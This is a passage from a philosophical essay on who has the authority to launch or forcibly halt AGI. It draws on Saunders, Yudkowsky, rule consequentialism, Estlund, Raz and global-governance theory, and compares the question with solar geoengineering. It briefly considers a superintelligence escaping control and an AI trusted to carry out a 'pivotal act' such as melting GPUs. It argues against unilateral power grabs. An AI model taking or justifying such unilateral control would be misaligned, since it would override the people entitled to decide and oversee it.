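William Saunders spent three years at OpenAI preparing for systems smarter than most humans. He sometimes imagined himself as a physicist who joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from threatening the world with an atomic bomb, and then had to live with the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (Saunders, 2024), he observes that people had plausible consequentialist arguments both for joining the project and for using the bomb on Japan. He therefore looks for principles that work in many worlds, including those in which the person following them is biased, misinformed or manipulated. He says this is closer to rule consequentialism than to choosing each act by its expected results.

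The Manhattan Project also shows how an inventor can lose control of an invention. Leo Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible. Szilárd later petitioned President Truman to tell Japan the terms of surrender and let it respond before America used the bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and the general who ran the project looked for evidence that Szilárd had broken the law. A developer who calculates how much good AGI would do under its control could be making the same mistake of assuming it will keep that control. One of Saunders's eight principles is not to give power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.

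Another rule is to seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that the circumstances allow. At a minimum, someone without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision. Actors could cite "the circumstances" to excuse almost anything, but Saunders rejects vague appeals to secrecy and wants a specific account, based on current intelligence, of how consulting people would help an enemy.

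He also opposes imposing significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. He thinks independent people should review the evidence, and the benefits should exceed the harms by a wide margin. A ratio of 1.1 to 1 is too small for him, but 10 to 1 might be enough if the actor is confident that its figures are not wrong by a factor of ten.

That margin would have stopped the Westrian lab, because by the lab's own figures holding back was only three times as deadly as building AGI. It would not have stopped Norland, by whose figures holding back was nearly 13 times as deadly as bombing the labs. A wide margin alone therefore restrains moderate actors but not the most extreme one. The main safeguard has to be the independent review, because only an outsider can ask where Norland got its 80%.

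A developer in a race should write down the conditions under which it would stop, and should seriously try diplomacy even if success looks unlikely. It should also keep checking how close its rivals are. Saunders warns against racing "your own shadow", or hurrying because of a competitor whose progress you have not investigated.

Saunders began thinking about these principles while OpenAI was drafting its own rules for dangerous models. The draft defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included AI that could help create a weapon capable of causing millions of deaths, but did not say whether OpenAI would release such a system. A senior executive asked staff, in effect, whether they could not imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit not to, and it agreed not to release High or Critical systems unless it could reduce the risk. The chief executive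 could still overrule the safety advisers on whether a system was now safe enough. The senior executive was really asking for step 7, since OpenAI would have imposed the risk whenever it thought that was right.

### Distrusting your own case for power

Outside reviewers can find errors in an actor's evidence, but the actor may also have a bias that it cannot detect by thinking harder. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008) suggests that people evolved to believe sincerely that they would rule better than those in charge, and then to serve themselves once they had power. This tendency spread without anyone planning it, because ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants.

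If Yudkowsky is right, people who feel they should take power for everyone's good have little reason to trust the feeling, because they would probably have it even if it were wrong. He compares this to running on "corrupted hardware" and recommends that people refuse to cheat their way into power, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He avoids the milder wording "even when it seems to benefit the tribe" because people would reply that, in their case, it really would.

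Yudkowsky still considers this consequentialist reasoning, applied one level up. He thinks the results are awful when minds like ours let the end justify the means. The rule therefore depends on the direction of the bias. He imagines creatures that overestimate how much their self-serving acts harm others. They would refuse to breathe for fear of using someone else's oxygen, so they would need a rule to worry less.

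The essay refers to historical evidence about humans without presenting it, and one commenter asked whether people in power are more corrupt than others. The history of revolutions gives Yudkowsky's claim some support, but we can't infer from it how large the bias is in an AI executive or a defence minister. Both have something to gain, though. A government that closes every rival's laboratory to save humanity also becomes much more powerful.

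Yudkowsky would not apply the rule to a well-designed AI, since he thinks corruption by power is a biological adaptation that such a machine would lack. Even if a lab tried to avoid the problem by letting its AI decide whether to carry out a pivotal act, people at the lab would still choose what the AI valued, when to trust it and whether to switch it on. His later example of melting the world's GPUs would put a small group of people in the position his essay warns against.

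### Rule worship

Suppose a lab really could prevent a catastrophe by breaking one of these rules. If it obeys and people die, it seems to have cared more about the rule than about them. Critics of rule consequentialism call this rule worship.

If a rule had an exception for cases in which breaking it would do more good, it would no longer restrain anyone, because the exception would cover every case in which the act test and the rule test disagree. Hooker answers that we should judge a rule by what happens when people learn and accept it. Each added exception gives them another chance to convince themselves that it applies, and makes everyone else less sure of what they will do. For example, a lab that promised to wait for outside approval "unless the reviewers are mistaken" could go ahead whenever it disagreed with the reviewers.

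Someone who reaches rule consequentialism through step 5 faces a more awkward problem. Critics say it is incoherent to choose rules for their good results and then follow them when the results are bad. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooker replies that the theory contains no overriding command to do the most good. It holds only that results determine the best rules and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. He accepts that this defence may be weaker for people who start from a commitment to judging things by results, and step 5 is such a commitment.

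Act-consequentialists can follow the rules for a different reason. They can agree that breaking a rule is right whenever it really does more good, and still refuse to break it because nobody can reliably identify those occasions. The actor in the invented example needed a rule because it felt just as sure on the 30 occasions when it was wrong as on the 70 when it was right.

Under act-consequentialism, the best way to make decisions may differ from person to person, so an executive with an excellent forecasting record could ask for an exemption from the rules. But such records come from predicting events that happen often enough to score, such as elections and chip sales, and nobody has a record of correctly predicting human extinction.

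### When rivals ignore the rule

A rule that would be excellent if nearly everyone accepted it can also be disastrous if they don't. In one of Hooker's examples, ten people fall off a ship, and each of the ten people still on deck could easily throw a lifejacket, which would save everyone. But nine of them do nothing. If the tenth throws one lifejacket and then stops, that person has followed a rule that would have worked if the others had helped, but nine people may drown.

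If nine careful labs all wait for broad approval while a tenth builds AGI without any safety work, their restraint may help the worst developer win. Acceptance by 90% of people is enough for a rule against theft, since society can survive some thieves, but it may not be enough if one lab can kill everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Holly Smith with the related point that a rule's results depend on what the remaining 10% believe. If that 10% accept nearly the same rules as everyone else, there will be few conflicts, but if their rules are very different, enforcement matters much more.

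A conditional rule might help, with labs agreeing to hold back as long as their rivals do. Anthropic's current policy already makes some delays depend on what its competitors do. But each lab might decide for itself that the condition has failed. If they all suspected one another of cheating, they could all race without breaking the rule.

So the condition has to depend on facts that others can check. For Saunders, neither "maybe China could be scary" nor rough guesses about how quickly China could build data centres would justify the West in racing China. He wants people to track the actual construction. The rule should also limit what you may do when a rival cheats. If the others on the ship do nothing, you may throw more lifejackets, but you may not throw the others overboard. Similarly, a lab whose rival breaks an agreement might be free to resume research but still need outside approval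 to launch an AGI and have no right to bomb anyone.

### When every option is a disaster

Hooker's main answer to the charge of rule worship is that the best code would include an overriding rule to prevent disaster, even if that means breaking other rules. According to Woodard's *Reasons for Rule Consequentialists* (2022), Hooker justifies this rule by arguing that a code with it would have better results than one without it. Leonard Kahn contends in *Rule consequentialism and disasters* (2013) that every plausible ethical theory needs something similar, so adopting a different theory would not avoid the problem.

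The problem is severe for AGI. A chief executive who puts the risk at 2% can call a ten-year halt a disaster because of the cures it delays, while a head of state who puts the risk at 20% can call AGI itself a disaster. Each could use the exception to override the rules meant to restrain them, which would return the argument to step 7.

Hooker's rule about preventing disasters limits how much people must sacrifice, partly because teaching everyone a more demanding rule would be such a burden. *How Much is Rule-Consequentialism Really Willing to Give Up* (2016) argues that this burden does not limit the rule's demands when humanity's survival is at stake.

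One reply is that how big a disaster must be to justify breaking a rule depends on the rule. Woodard quotes Hooker's view that a small disaster can justify breaking a small promise, while only a "much larger disaster" can justify seriously injuring innocent people. Woollard (2022) defends this sliding scale in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*. Without it, the rules would either forbid breaking a promise to save a life or allow cutting off one person's legs to save another's life. On the same scale, an employee could break a confidentiality agreement to warn the public about a dangerous model, but a government would need a far greater emergency to justify bombing the lab.

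There is no exact point at which a threatened harm becomes bad enough to justify breaking a rule. Woollard discusses Kahn's story of a demon who will torture eight million Londoners for a year unless John tells a lie. John should clearly lie. Kahn then reduces the number of victims one at a time and asks when the threat stops being a disaster, a question he thinks has a precise answer. Woollard replies that even one victim would justify most lies. Where the sacrifice is greater, such as cutting off someone's finger, she doubts that there is an exact number, because people could not easily learn a code that treated the difference between *n* and *n* − 1 victims as enormously important.

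She counts this vagueness in favour of Hooker's theory, and for everyday decisions she is probably right. But an executive with billions of dollars at stake should not settle a vague case. The exception could instead apply only if independent judges agreed that a disaster was coming and that breaking the rule would prevent it. As in a vote among labs, requiring unanimity would block almost every mistaken exception but also many justified ones, so a majority vote is probably a better test.

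The judges can save time by considering likely emergencies in advance, as Saunders suggests. Asking about hypothetical situations also reveals less about what a lab is doing. Some emergencies will still develop too fast for any panel. A developer should be able to shut down its own system without asking anyone, since it can usually restart the system if the shutdown was a mistake.

None of this helps if the judges refuse and the actor is right. Norland would have to hold back while believing that everyone was likely to die, and that belief might sometimes be correct. Supporters of the rule have to accept this, but they can answer that the alternative is to let every equally certain government attack, including those that are wrong.

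### How good the judges are

The case for binding rules shows that step 7 does not follow from steps 5 and 6. If only results count, then so do the results of letting every confident actor follow its own estimates, and these could easily be worse than the results of restraining such actors. This argument does not establish which restraint is best.

In the earlier example, outside checks did well because reviewers caught 24 of the 30 mistakes. If they caught only 12, checking would work best only when a mistake killed between about 163 million and 194 million people. Actors would do better to trust themselves when losses were smaller, and to decide jointly when they were larger. Nobody knows how well outside reviewers would judge a decision to launch AGI or to stop it by force, or how often confident actors are right. People can study how reviewers perform on smaller decisions, but a panel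 that is good at spotting a dangerous chemical might be poor at judging a new kind of mind.

If the case for these rules rests only on results, the best rule might be to let one company or government decide for the whole world, provided it was much better at these judgements than everyone else and the others could be sure of it. Anyone who would still object needs a reason that does not depend on how often the decider is wrong.

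## Being right and having the right to decide

Suppose every figure the Westrian lab relies on is correct. Its AGI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and the AGI that a careless rival would otherwise build has a 15% chance. Complaints about overconfidence, bias and the unilateralist's curse then don't apply to this lab, because it has made no mistake. Many people would still want to know why a company gets to make this decision for eight billion others.

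### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), the philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to conclude that people have authority over everyone else because they know what should be done. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them. A doctor knows more than the patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

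Most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so Estlund needs something to take consent's place. He proposes that political power requires a justification acceptable from every "qualified" point of view. Even if the pope had direct knowledge of God's will, it would not follow that a state could coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists would be mistaken, but their point of view would still be qualified. Some views are disqualified, such as the belief that one's own race should rule the others, but Estlund leaves the full list open.

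An engineer who puts the risk from AGI at 2% surely holds a qualified view, and so does one who puts it at 20%. So do Barnett, who wants cures soon, and a grandmother who would refuse even a 1% risk for her grandchildren's sake. The lab's case for launching assumes that its own figures are right, and reasonable people can reject that assumption even when it is true. They can also reject the premise behind Norland's case for bombing, that any AGI has an 80% chance of killing everyone.

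Tests of this kind have a well-known difficulty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) attributes to Thomas Christiano and Jeremy Waldron. Reasonable people will disagree unless we define "reasonable" so strictly that the definition itself becomes controversial. In the AGI dispute, one camp could call anybody who would accept a 10% risk of extinction unreasonable, and the other could say the same of anybody who would let patients wait for cures. Each camp would then find that everyone it counted as reasonable accepted its plans.

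A lab might also object that it isn't claiming authority over anyone. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid actions through commands, and a lab that trains a model commands nobody. A forced halt consists almost entirely of commands and their enforcement, so his theory, read strictly, applies more directly to the halt than to the training.

But the lab gains little from this, because Estlund thinks invading people's lives is harder to justify than giving them orders. He thinks a refusal to accept someone's authority can fail to count if refusing is morally wrong. Suppose a friend who has helped you a lot recently asks you to help clean a garage under their direction. If it would be wrong to refuse, Estlund thinks you are obliged to follow their directions even if you do refuse. But if you wrongly refuse to lend the friend your car, they still may not take it. He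 repeats this limit in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009), where he calls the argument plausible for authority but not for coercion or other invasive acts.

Exposing people to a chance of death is much more like taking the car than like cleaning the garage. So even if people would be wrong to turn down AGI's benefits, the lab could not treat their refusal as consent. A government that bombed the lab could not treat the refusal of the people living nearby as consent either.

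### Raz and the expert lab

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the lab a better argument. He holds that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would probably act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by following your own judgement. He calls this the service conception, because an authority earns its position by serving the people under it. In *The Problem of Authority*, he acknowledges that many people found the account implausible and revises parts of it.

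Governments already have reasons to protect their citizens from extinction and disease. If the lab is the best judge of when to launch, governments may protect them better from both by obeying its request to be left alone. But Raz's view gives authority to whoever judges best, so if a safety institute judged better than the lab and ordered it to stop, the institute would have authority instead.

Critics think the view makes authority too easy to acquire. Stephen Darwall gives the example of a financial adviser whose client would do better by following every instruction. The client would be foolish to ignore the adviser, but does not owe the adviser obedience. Christiano adapts a story about George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he would be worse at it than anyone else they could hire. George slows production by taking the job and following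 orders, so the Nazis seem to have authority over him under Raz's test.

Raz's partial answer is that deciding for yourself sometimes matters more than deciding well. Government psychologists might pick better friends for you than you would, but you should still choose your own. Deciding how much danger to accept in return for a longer life looks like a similar choice. But with AGI, nobody can make that choice only for themselves.

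Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, accepts that expertise could justify authority but concludes that political experts don't have such authority. He argues that deferring to an expert helps only if you are better at recognising the expert than at answering the original question. This condition is often easy to meet. If a passenger on a plane has a heart attack and a doctor tells you how to help, you should do as the doctor says. You can judge a shoemaker without being able to make shoes, because you can tell whether the shoes fit.

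Viehoff argues that moral judgement is different because you can only check someone's moral record by using your own moral judgement. People with different values will therefore recognise different experts, but political authority requires most of the community to recognise the same one. A patient who wants cures quickly might think a lab's decisions excellent, while a neighbour who cares most about future generations might think them appalling.

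The chance that an AI will escape is a factual matter, so a lab could in principle prove its expertise in estimating it. No lab has done so yet, since nobody has launched a superintelligence. Even if a lab proved its expertise, people would still disagree about whether a remaining 5% risk was worth taking.

Viehoff also distinguishes obeying people because they are experts from appointing experts to an office that has authority for other reasons. If a legislature put the best engineers in charge of testing AI, developers would have to obey them because of their office, and would have to obey mediocre engineers appointed to the same office. So the Westrian lab's skill is a good reason for a body with the authority to appoint it to do so, but does not entitle the lab to appoint itself.

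### Why disagreement calls for a procedure

Waldron and Christiano start from the fact that people disagree about the arrangements they must all live under. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, one person can get their way completely only if someone else does not. People who impose their view take a larger say than they allow anyone else, even if the view is correct. A procedure that gives everyone an equal say avoids this. Waldron defends such a procedure as respect for people's opinions, and Christiano as equal concern for their interests.

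Christiano adds that justice must be visible. People who think a law unjust can at least see that their votes counted as much as anyone's. Critics ask why seeing this should matter more than getting a just result. Their objection is especially strong for AGI, because a visibly fair vote could still lead to extinction.

Otherwise, AGI fits the argument unusually well. Countries that disagree can't each set their own policy on a superintelligence that affects everyone, the way they can on schools or taxes.

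Estlund argues that a good procedure must be fair and also do better than chance at finding the right answer. Flipping a coin is fair because it treats everyone equally, giving no one any influence, but hardly anyone would let a coin decide whether to launch AGI. Estlund's model is the jury trial. A jailer who privately believes a convicted prisoner is innocent may not release him, and neighbours who believe an acquitted man is guilty may not punish him. Verdicts have this force even when they are wrong, partly because evidence and cross-examination make trials more accurate than guesswork.

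A mass vote on AGI could be much more or much less accurate than a coin flip, depending on how likely each voter is to be right. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that large majorities can be very reliable. If 1,000 people each have an independent 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. With 10,000 people, that rises to about 98%. But if each of the 10,000 has a 49% chance, the majority will be right just 2% of the time.

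Estlund doesn't base his argument on this theorem, because people who share a prejudice can easily be right less often than a coin toss. This might well be true of voters who get their ideas about AI from the same films or advertisements. He relies instead on people reasoning together. That makes public debate essential to any vote on AGI, and it supports Häggström's demand for an election in which voters understand the risk.

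Suppose the whole world holds a fair, well-informed vote and approves a launch, while Norland still believes that any AGI will probably kill everyone. Estlund thinks citizens should pay a somewhat unjust tax if a proper democratic process imposed it. He says this duty must have limits, but not where they lie. It is hard to believe that anyone must stand by while others do something that will probably end humanity. Yet if everyone who expects that outcome may resist, the vote can't settle the dispute. Philosophers developed these theories with taxes and trials in mind, and the theories give no clear answer here.

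### Who could decide for the world

National legislatures have working procedures, but each represents only some of the people at risk. If the US Congress authorised an AGI launch, it would be acting for about 4% of them. Congress would represent the same people if it passed a ban, though a ban would not put foreigners in new danger of extinction.

A treaty covers more people. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) reject three standards for an international body's right to rule: the consent of states, the consent of democratic states, and global democracy. They reject the consent of states because many governments are undemocratic and violate their citizens' rights.

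In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, Christiano and Stefan Sciaraffa add that states do not bargain as equals. Poor countries usually lose more than rich ones if talks fail, and they can't send as many experts. But Christiano and Sciaraffa don't think global democracy is ready to replace treaties, because there are no global parties or civic associations like those that make national democracy work. Christiano describes his own project as finding out how far democratic principles can go while states remain central.

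On one compromise view, an international institution is legitimate to the extent that highly representative states agreed to it after fair negotiation, provided that it doesn't systematically undermine basic human interests. If a state refuses to join because of a reasonable disagreement, others should respect its decision, but an irrational refusal does not deserve the same respect.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would do poorly on this test. They give control to the United States and China because those countries have the power, and because an agreement is easier to change when few parties must approve. They suggest economic sanctions if other states need stronger incentives to join. The treaty can't work without China's agreement, but China's citizens did not freely elect the government that would sign for them. Christiano defends relying on states by arguing that nearly all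 of them respond to their people to some degree, and that no other kind of international body is likely to do better soon.

The solid majority of the world's population that Häggström asks for has the great advantage of matching the voters to the people at risk.

### Hard cases for a world majority

A majority can accept a danger that falls mainly on other people. Estlund observes that if one person can block any proposal, the existing arrangement stays in place whether or not it is just. But if nobody has a veto, the lone victim of a cruel proposal may have no protection.

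The risk of extinction is less troubling in this respect, since people who vote for a launch are risking their own lives too. Other harms are less evenly spread. Rich countries might approve an AGI that left poor countries permanently under their control. Christiano could reject that vote, because a majority's authority comes from people's equality and so does not extend to destroying it. It is less clear what he should say if healthy voters approve a long halt and dying patients lose their chance of a cure. The healthy would not have made the sick lesser citizens, but they would have chosen a policy whose worst harms they will probably avoid.

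One way to protect minorities is to require a majority in every region. But if each of seven regions had an independent 70% chance of approving a proposal, all seven would approve it only about 8% of the time. The more groups we protect this way, the closer we come to giving everyone a veto.

Children have the most years to lose, and roughly three in ten people alive are under 18. They could vote later if the decision waited. People not yet born can't vote, but we could appoint a trustee to speak for them. The trustee would have to decide whether never being born is a loss to anyone, a question that divides Bostrom from his critics. We could also give some preference to decisions that later generations can reverse, such as a halt, although ending it wouldn't help patients who had died in the meantime.

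Countries without free elections are another problem. China has about 17% of the world's people. If its government reported that 99% of them supported a launch, and only 42% of everyone else did, the world total would still be nearly 52%. Leaving China out would avoid this problem, but it would also deny a say to more than a billion people whose government already denies them one.

Labs can also keep building while the world argues about how to vote. Every delay benefits them if they may continue until there is a decision, and benefits their opponents if they must stop. Someone has to choose a rule for the meantime, and it would be unfair to let either side choose it alone. A short standstill that ended automatically would prejudge the outcome less than a permanent rule, but states would still have to agree to it.

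### What public support can show

Some campaigners have made public support a condition for building superintelligence. The non-profit Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its signatories want development prohibited until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The statement had more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from the left and the right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The Future of Life Institute later listed about 134,000.

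These two conditions avoid the expert/boss fallacy. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe, but their approval would not be enough to go ahead. The statement leaves open who counts as the public and how much support is "strong". It also requires public buy-in only for lifting the prohibition, and Andreessen could fairly ask why imposing one doesn't require it too.

Supporters of a prohibition could answer that they already have public support, at least in America. Two days before the statement appeared, the institute published a survey of 2,000 US adults, 64% of whom wanted developers to hold off on superhuman AI at least until they could prove it safe. But the institute was campaigning for a prohibition, and a survey of Americans provides little evidence of opinion elsewhere.

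But a poll does not authorise anyone to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* traces the descriptive meaning of legitimacy to the sociologist Max Weber. In that sense, a government is legitimate if people believe it has the right to rule. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish being believed to have that right from actually having it. People can be wrong about who has the right, so even a poll on that question would not settle it.

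People who give the same answer to a poll may also want different things. Someone who wants developers to hold off might favour stricter testing, a temporary pause or a permanent ban, and might not trust the government to impose any of them. Respondents don't have to hear the other side before they answer, and officials don't have to carry out the result. A sheriff could not lock up a defendant without a trial because 64% of the town thought he was guilty, even if they were right.

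Polls are still useful evidence. If a lab claims the public has quietly accepted the risk, the institute's survey offers little support for that claim. Legislators can also use polls to decide which questions to put to a proper vote.

### If nobody can authorise anything

A defender of step 5 could reply that all of this is irrelevant, because no existing body can authorise either AGI or a global halt on behalf of humanity. Scher and colleagues admit that even their treaty lacks the necessary political will. If everyone must wait for a procedure that doesn't exist, the outcome will be whatever happens by default.

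This objection is serious, and both camps can abuse the demand for authorisation by applying it only to the other side. Labs currently build unless somebody stops them, so they can carry on if only governments that want to intervene need the world's permission. Supporters of a halt get their way if only the labs need it. A fair demand would apply to both launching AGI and forcing a halt, and neither can currently meet it.

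Estlund would deny that this makes the standard wrong. His example is dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy to do even though you almost certainly never will. People may be able to do what they are unlikely to do, and only inability would excuse them. Governments that could negotiate a fair procedure but choose not to therefore can't use its absence as an excuse. A single lab has a better excuse because it can't create a world assembly, but it can submit its plans to existing bodies.

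When nobody has the authority to decide, the most capable person does not automatically gain it. If a town has no judge, its best detective does not acquire the right to sentence people to prison. The detective may be justified in holding a violent man overnight, but that permission is much narrower than a right to sentence him.

Still, a standard that every option fails doesn't help much in choosing between them. Buchanan and Keohane warn against letting "the best" become "the enemy of the good", because people need working institutions to build fairer ones. They offer their own standard only "for the time being", and one of its criteria is whether an institution can revise its goals by listening to outsiders. *The politics of legitimacy* (2010) objects that they mistake political disagreement for a lack of knowledge that better information would fix. It suggests treating their criteria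 as a list of values that people can use to justify an institution, and paying more attention to whom they are justifying it.

An institution can realise such values more or less fully, so it can also be more or less legitimate. Christiano and Sciaraffa suggest that the present international system may be "not very legitimate though it may have some legitimacy". The table applies this idea of degrees of legitimacy to AGI.

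| Who decides | Who has a say | What can others do about it? |
|---|---|---|
| One lab | Its executives, board and investors | Very little once a superintelligence escapes |
| One government, using force abroad | Its leaders and perhaps its voters | Protest or retaliate |
| The US Congress | About 4% of the world's people, through representatives | Lobby, while American voters can elect a new Congress |
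| The United States and China, by treaty | Two governments, one of them freely elected | Recommend changes or refuse to join, at the risk of sanctions |
| Many representative states, after fair negotiation | Most of their citizens, indirectly | Renegotiate or withdraw |
| An informed majority of the world's adults | Nearly everyone except children | Campaign for another vote, if the decision is reversible |

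None of these procedures has every individual's consent, but the rows still differ a great deal. A lab that launches alone and a government that bombs alone are both near the top of the table, where the fewest people have a say, while a fair treaty could permit a launch or forbid it. Someone who cares about legitimacy therefore has a reason to prefer some ways of building AGI to some ways of halting it, and vice versa.

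How much expected harm we should accept for a more legitimate decision is a separate question, which these philosophers don't answer. Almost nobody would obey a fair vote if doing so were certain to cause extinction. But anyone who accepts step 5 must give legitimacy no weight. On that view, if the Westrian lab's figures were correct and favoured launching by a single expected death, the lab would be permitted to launch even after the rest of the world had heard its case, understood it and voted no.

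## Solar geoengineering as a parallel case

Solar geoengineering, a form of the parallel Häggström suggested, would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space. Like superintelligence, it is a technology that one state could use on everyone. Nobody has launched a superintelligence over the world's objections, but people have argued about solar geoengineering for long enough to show what they demand of an actor who says that doing nothing would be worse.

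### A sunshade of droplets

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the method that gets the most attention. High-flying aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, where it would form tiny droplets that block about 1% of incoming sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions do the same. The economist Martin Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, notes that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth's surface by about 0.5°C over the next year or two before the effect wore off.

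Weitzman cites an estimate that offsetting this century's projected warming would cost about $8 billion a year. Later estimates are higher, at about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, but that is still under 0.02% of world economic output. These figures cover only the cost of delivering the particles. In *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010) compares judging geoengineering by this cost to deciding whether to have brain surgery by the price of the knife.

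The droplets could damage the ozone layer and would do nothing to stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. They would also change rainfall. According to *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026), injection could start lowering the average temperature within months, but climate models give conflicting results on whether some regions would get more rain or less.

The droplets fall out of the sky within a year or two, but Weitzman reports a calculation that about 70% of the peak increase in carbon dioxide would remain a century after all emissions stopped. Someone would have to keep spraying for a very long time. If they stopped suddenly, the hidden warming would return within years, giving people and ecosystems much less time to adapt than if nobody had ever sprayed. Scientists call this termination shock. Gardiner considers a case in which the droplets hide 2°C to 6°C of warming, and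 says many scientists believe the world would soon be committed to spraying indefinitely. Reducing the spraying slowly would avoid the shock, but the warming would still arrive unless someone had removed the carbon dioxide.

The seven steps of the AGI argument apply to this case with few changes. Spraying would expose billions of people to new risks without their consent. Preventing a threatened country from spraying would leave its people facing heat and floods they never agreed to either.

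### The free driver

Most of the economics of climate change is about free riders, the countries that let others pay for cutting emissions. Weitzman thinks solar geoengineering creates nearly the opposite problem. It is cheap enough for any determined country with a medium-sized economy to do, and other countries would find it hard to cancel the effect. The country that wants the most cooling, which Weitzman calls the free driver, therefore sets the level for everyone.

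Suppose the world contains three countries. A cold country with 20% of the world's people wants no cooling, a mild one with 50% wants 0.5°C, and a hot one with 30% wants 1.5°C. If each may act alone, the hot country sprays until the world has cooled by 1.5°C, and the other two have to accept more cooling than they want.

In Weitzman's model, each person suffers three points of harm for every degree of cooling beyond the level they want and one point for every degree short of it. He assumes that too much cooling is worse than too little because it may be more dangerous. The table shows the total harm for every 100 people, first with these weights and then with the weights reversed.

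| Amount of cooling | Harm if too much is three times as bad | Harm if too little is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 210 |
| 0.5°C, the mild country's choice | 60 | 100 |
| 1.5°C, the hot country's choice | 240 | 80 |

With Weitzman's weights, letting the hot country decide is much worse than doing nothing. Unlike the actor who goes ahead in the unilateralist's curse, the hot country has not made a mistake, and it may know exactly what is good for its own people.

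Weitzman proves that a vote can find the level of cooling that does the least harm. A little more cooling hurts each person who already has enough three times as much as it helps each person who wants more, so it is worth having only if the people who want more outnumber the others by more than three to one. The voting rule therefore requires a three-quarters majority to increase the cooling but lets one quarter of voters reduce it. In the example, the mild and hot countries have enough votes to approve 0.5°C. The hot country cannot raise the level further with its 30%, and the cold country cannot lower it with its 20%.

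If the weights are reversed, perhaps because the climate is close to a dangerous tipping point, the hot country's choice is the best of the three. Although a defender of step 7 could find this reassuring, the world gets the good result by luck, because the hot country considers only its own people and would choose 1.5°C in either case.

The proof depends on everyone having the same ratio between the two kinds of harm. Weitzman admits that he picked three to one somewhat arbitrarily and that his proposed world assembly, with votes in proportion to population, is almost surely naive. He would like countries to agree on the ratio at a constitutional convention well before anyone is tempted to spray, while they are still unsure whether the rule will help or hurt them.

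### Starting is easier than continuing

Horton's *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (2011) calls the fear that one state will act alone "largely misplaced". Horton argues that states' interests and constraints are more likely to push them towards cooperation. A country that sprayed alone would have to keep its aircraft flying for decades while its trading partners imposed sanctions and its enemies planned attacks on its airfields. Gardiner similarly doubts that the major powers would happily stand aside while one country changed their climate. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

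Others are less confident. Martin and Moore (2025), in *Geoengineering Wars and Atmospheric Governance*, expect worsening heat and frustration with slow negotiations to make acting alone more attractive. They note that many states, and even some private actors, could afford solar geoengineering, and that almost no global institutions exist to govern it. Rita Floyd of the University of Birmingham also thinks that use by one actor or a small coalition is becoming more likely, and asks what the just war tradition, which sets moral conditions for fighting, implies about such use.

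Both sides may be right, because Horton's argument is strongest against lasting deployment. A desperate government could start spraying, stop three years later under pressure from its neighbours, and still have caused a war or a failed harvest. Weitzman's model leaves out sanctions, bargaining and force, so it describes what a free driver would want to do but overstates how easily it could do it.

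### Who created the emergency

Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, revived scientific interest in sulphur injection in 2006. He thought cutting emissions was by far the better policy but saw little sign that governments would do it. Gardiner reconstructs the argument that grew out of this position as follows. If emissions don't fall, people may one day have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering. Geoengineering would be the lesser evil, so on this argument scientists should start research now to make sure the option exists.

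Gardiner thinks this needs close examination precisely because it looks hard to resist, since people who claim an emergency are usually asking to be excused from the normal rules. He first asks whether the emergency has to happen. If toddlers might fall into a pond, you can build a wall around it, and you should not spend all your time practising rescues. Governments could fund a crash programme to develop cheap clean energy, store solar panels for rapid installation, or prepare to take in refugees. Research on geoengineering might also help cause the emergency by making governments feel they can put off cutting emissions.

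Gardiner also asks who would be responsible for the emergency. Rich countries' emissions would have caused most of it, and later generations would have to deal with it. Someone who puts other people in terrible danger through their own moral failure owes them more than a harmful way out. Gardiner suggests that the people responsible might have to pay very large compensation or bear the risks of geoengineering themselves.

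To show what is wrong with preparing only for the worst case, he imagines a family that reasons in the same way. Climate change may lead to chaos, in which it would be better to fight than to starve, so the parents take their children out of school and train them for combat. Even if every step is plausible, the parents are avoiding their responsibility to help prevent the chaos.

A defender of geoengineering could reply that blame is irrelevant once the water is rising, because a farmer in Bangladesh faces the same flood whoever burned the coal. That is a good defence of spraying by Bangladesh, which has emitted very little, but a much weaker defence of spraying by the United States. Step 5 cannot account for the fact that the two countries could carry out the same programme, with the same expected harm, and have unequal claims to be allowed to do it.

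The same distinction applies to AGI. A company that helped start the race is in the position of a rich emitter when it cites the race as its reason for building. A country that has no AGI programme and wants to stop the race is in Bangladesh's position, although this alone would not entitle it to bomb anyone.

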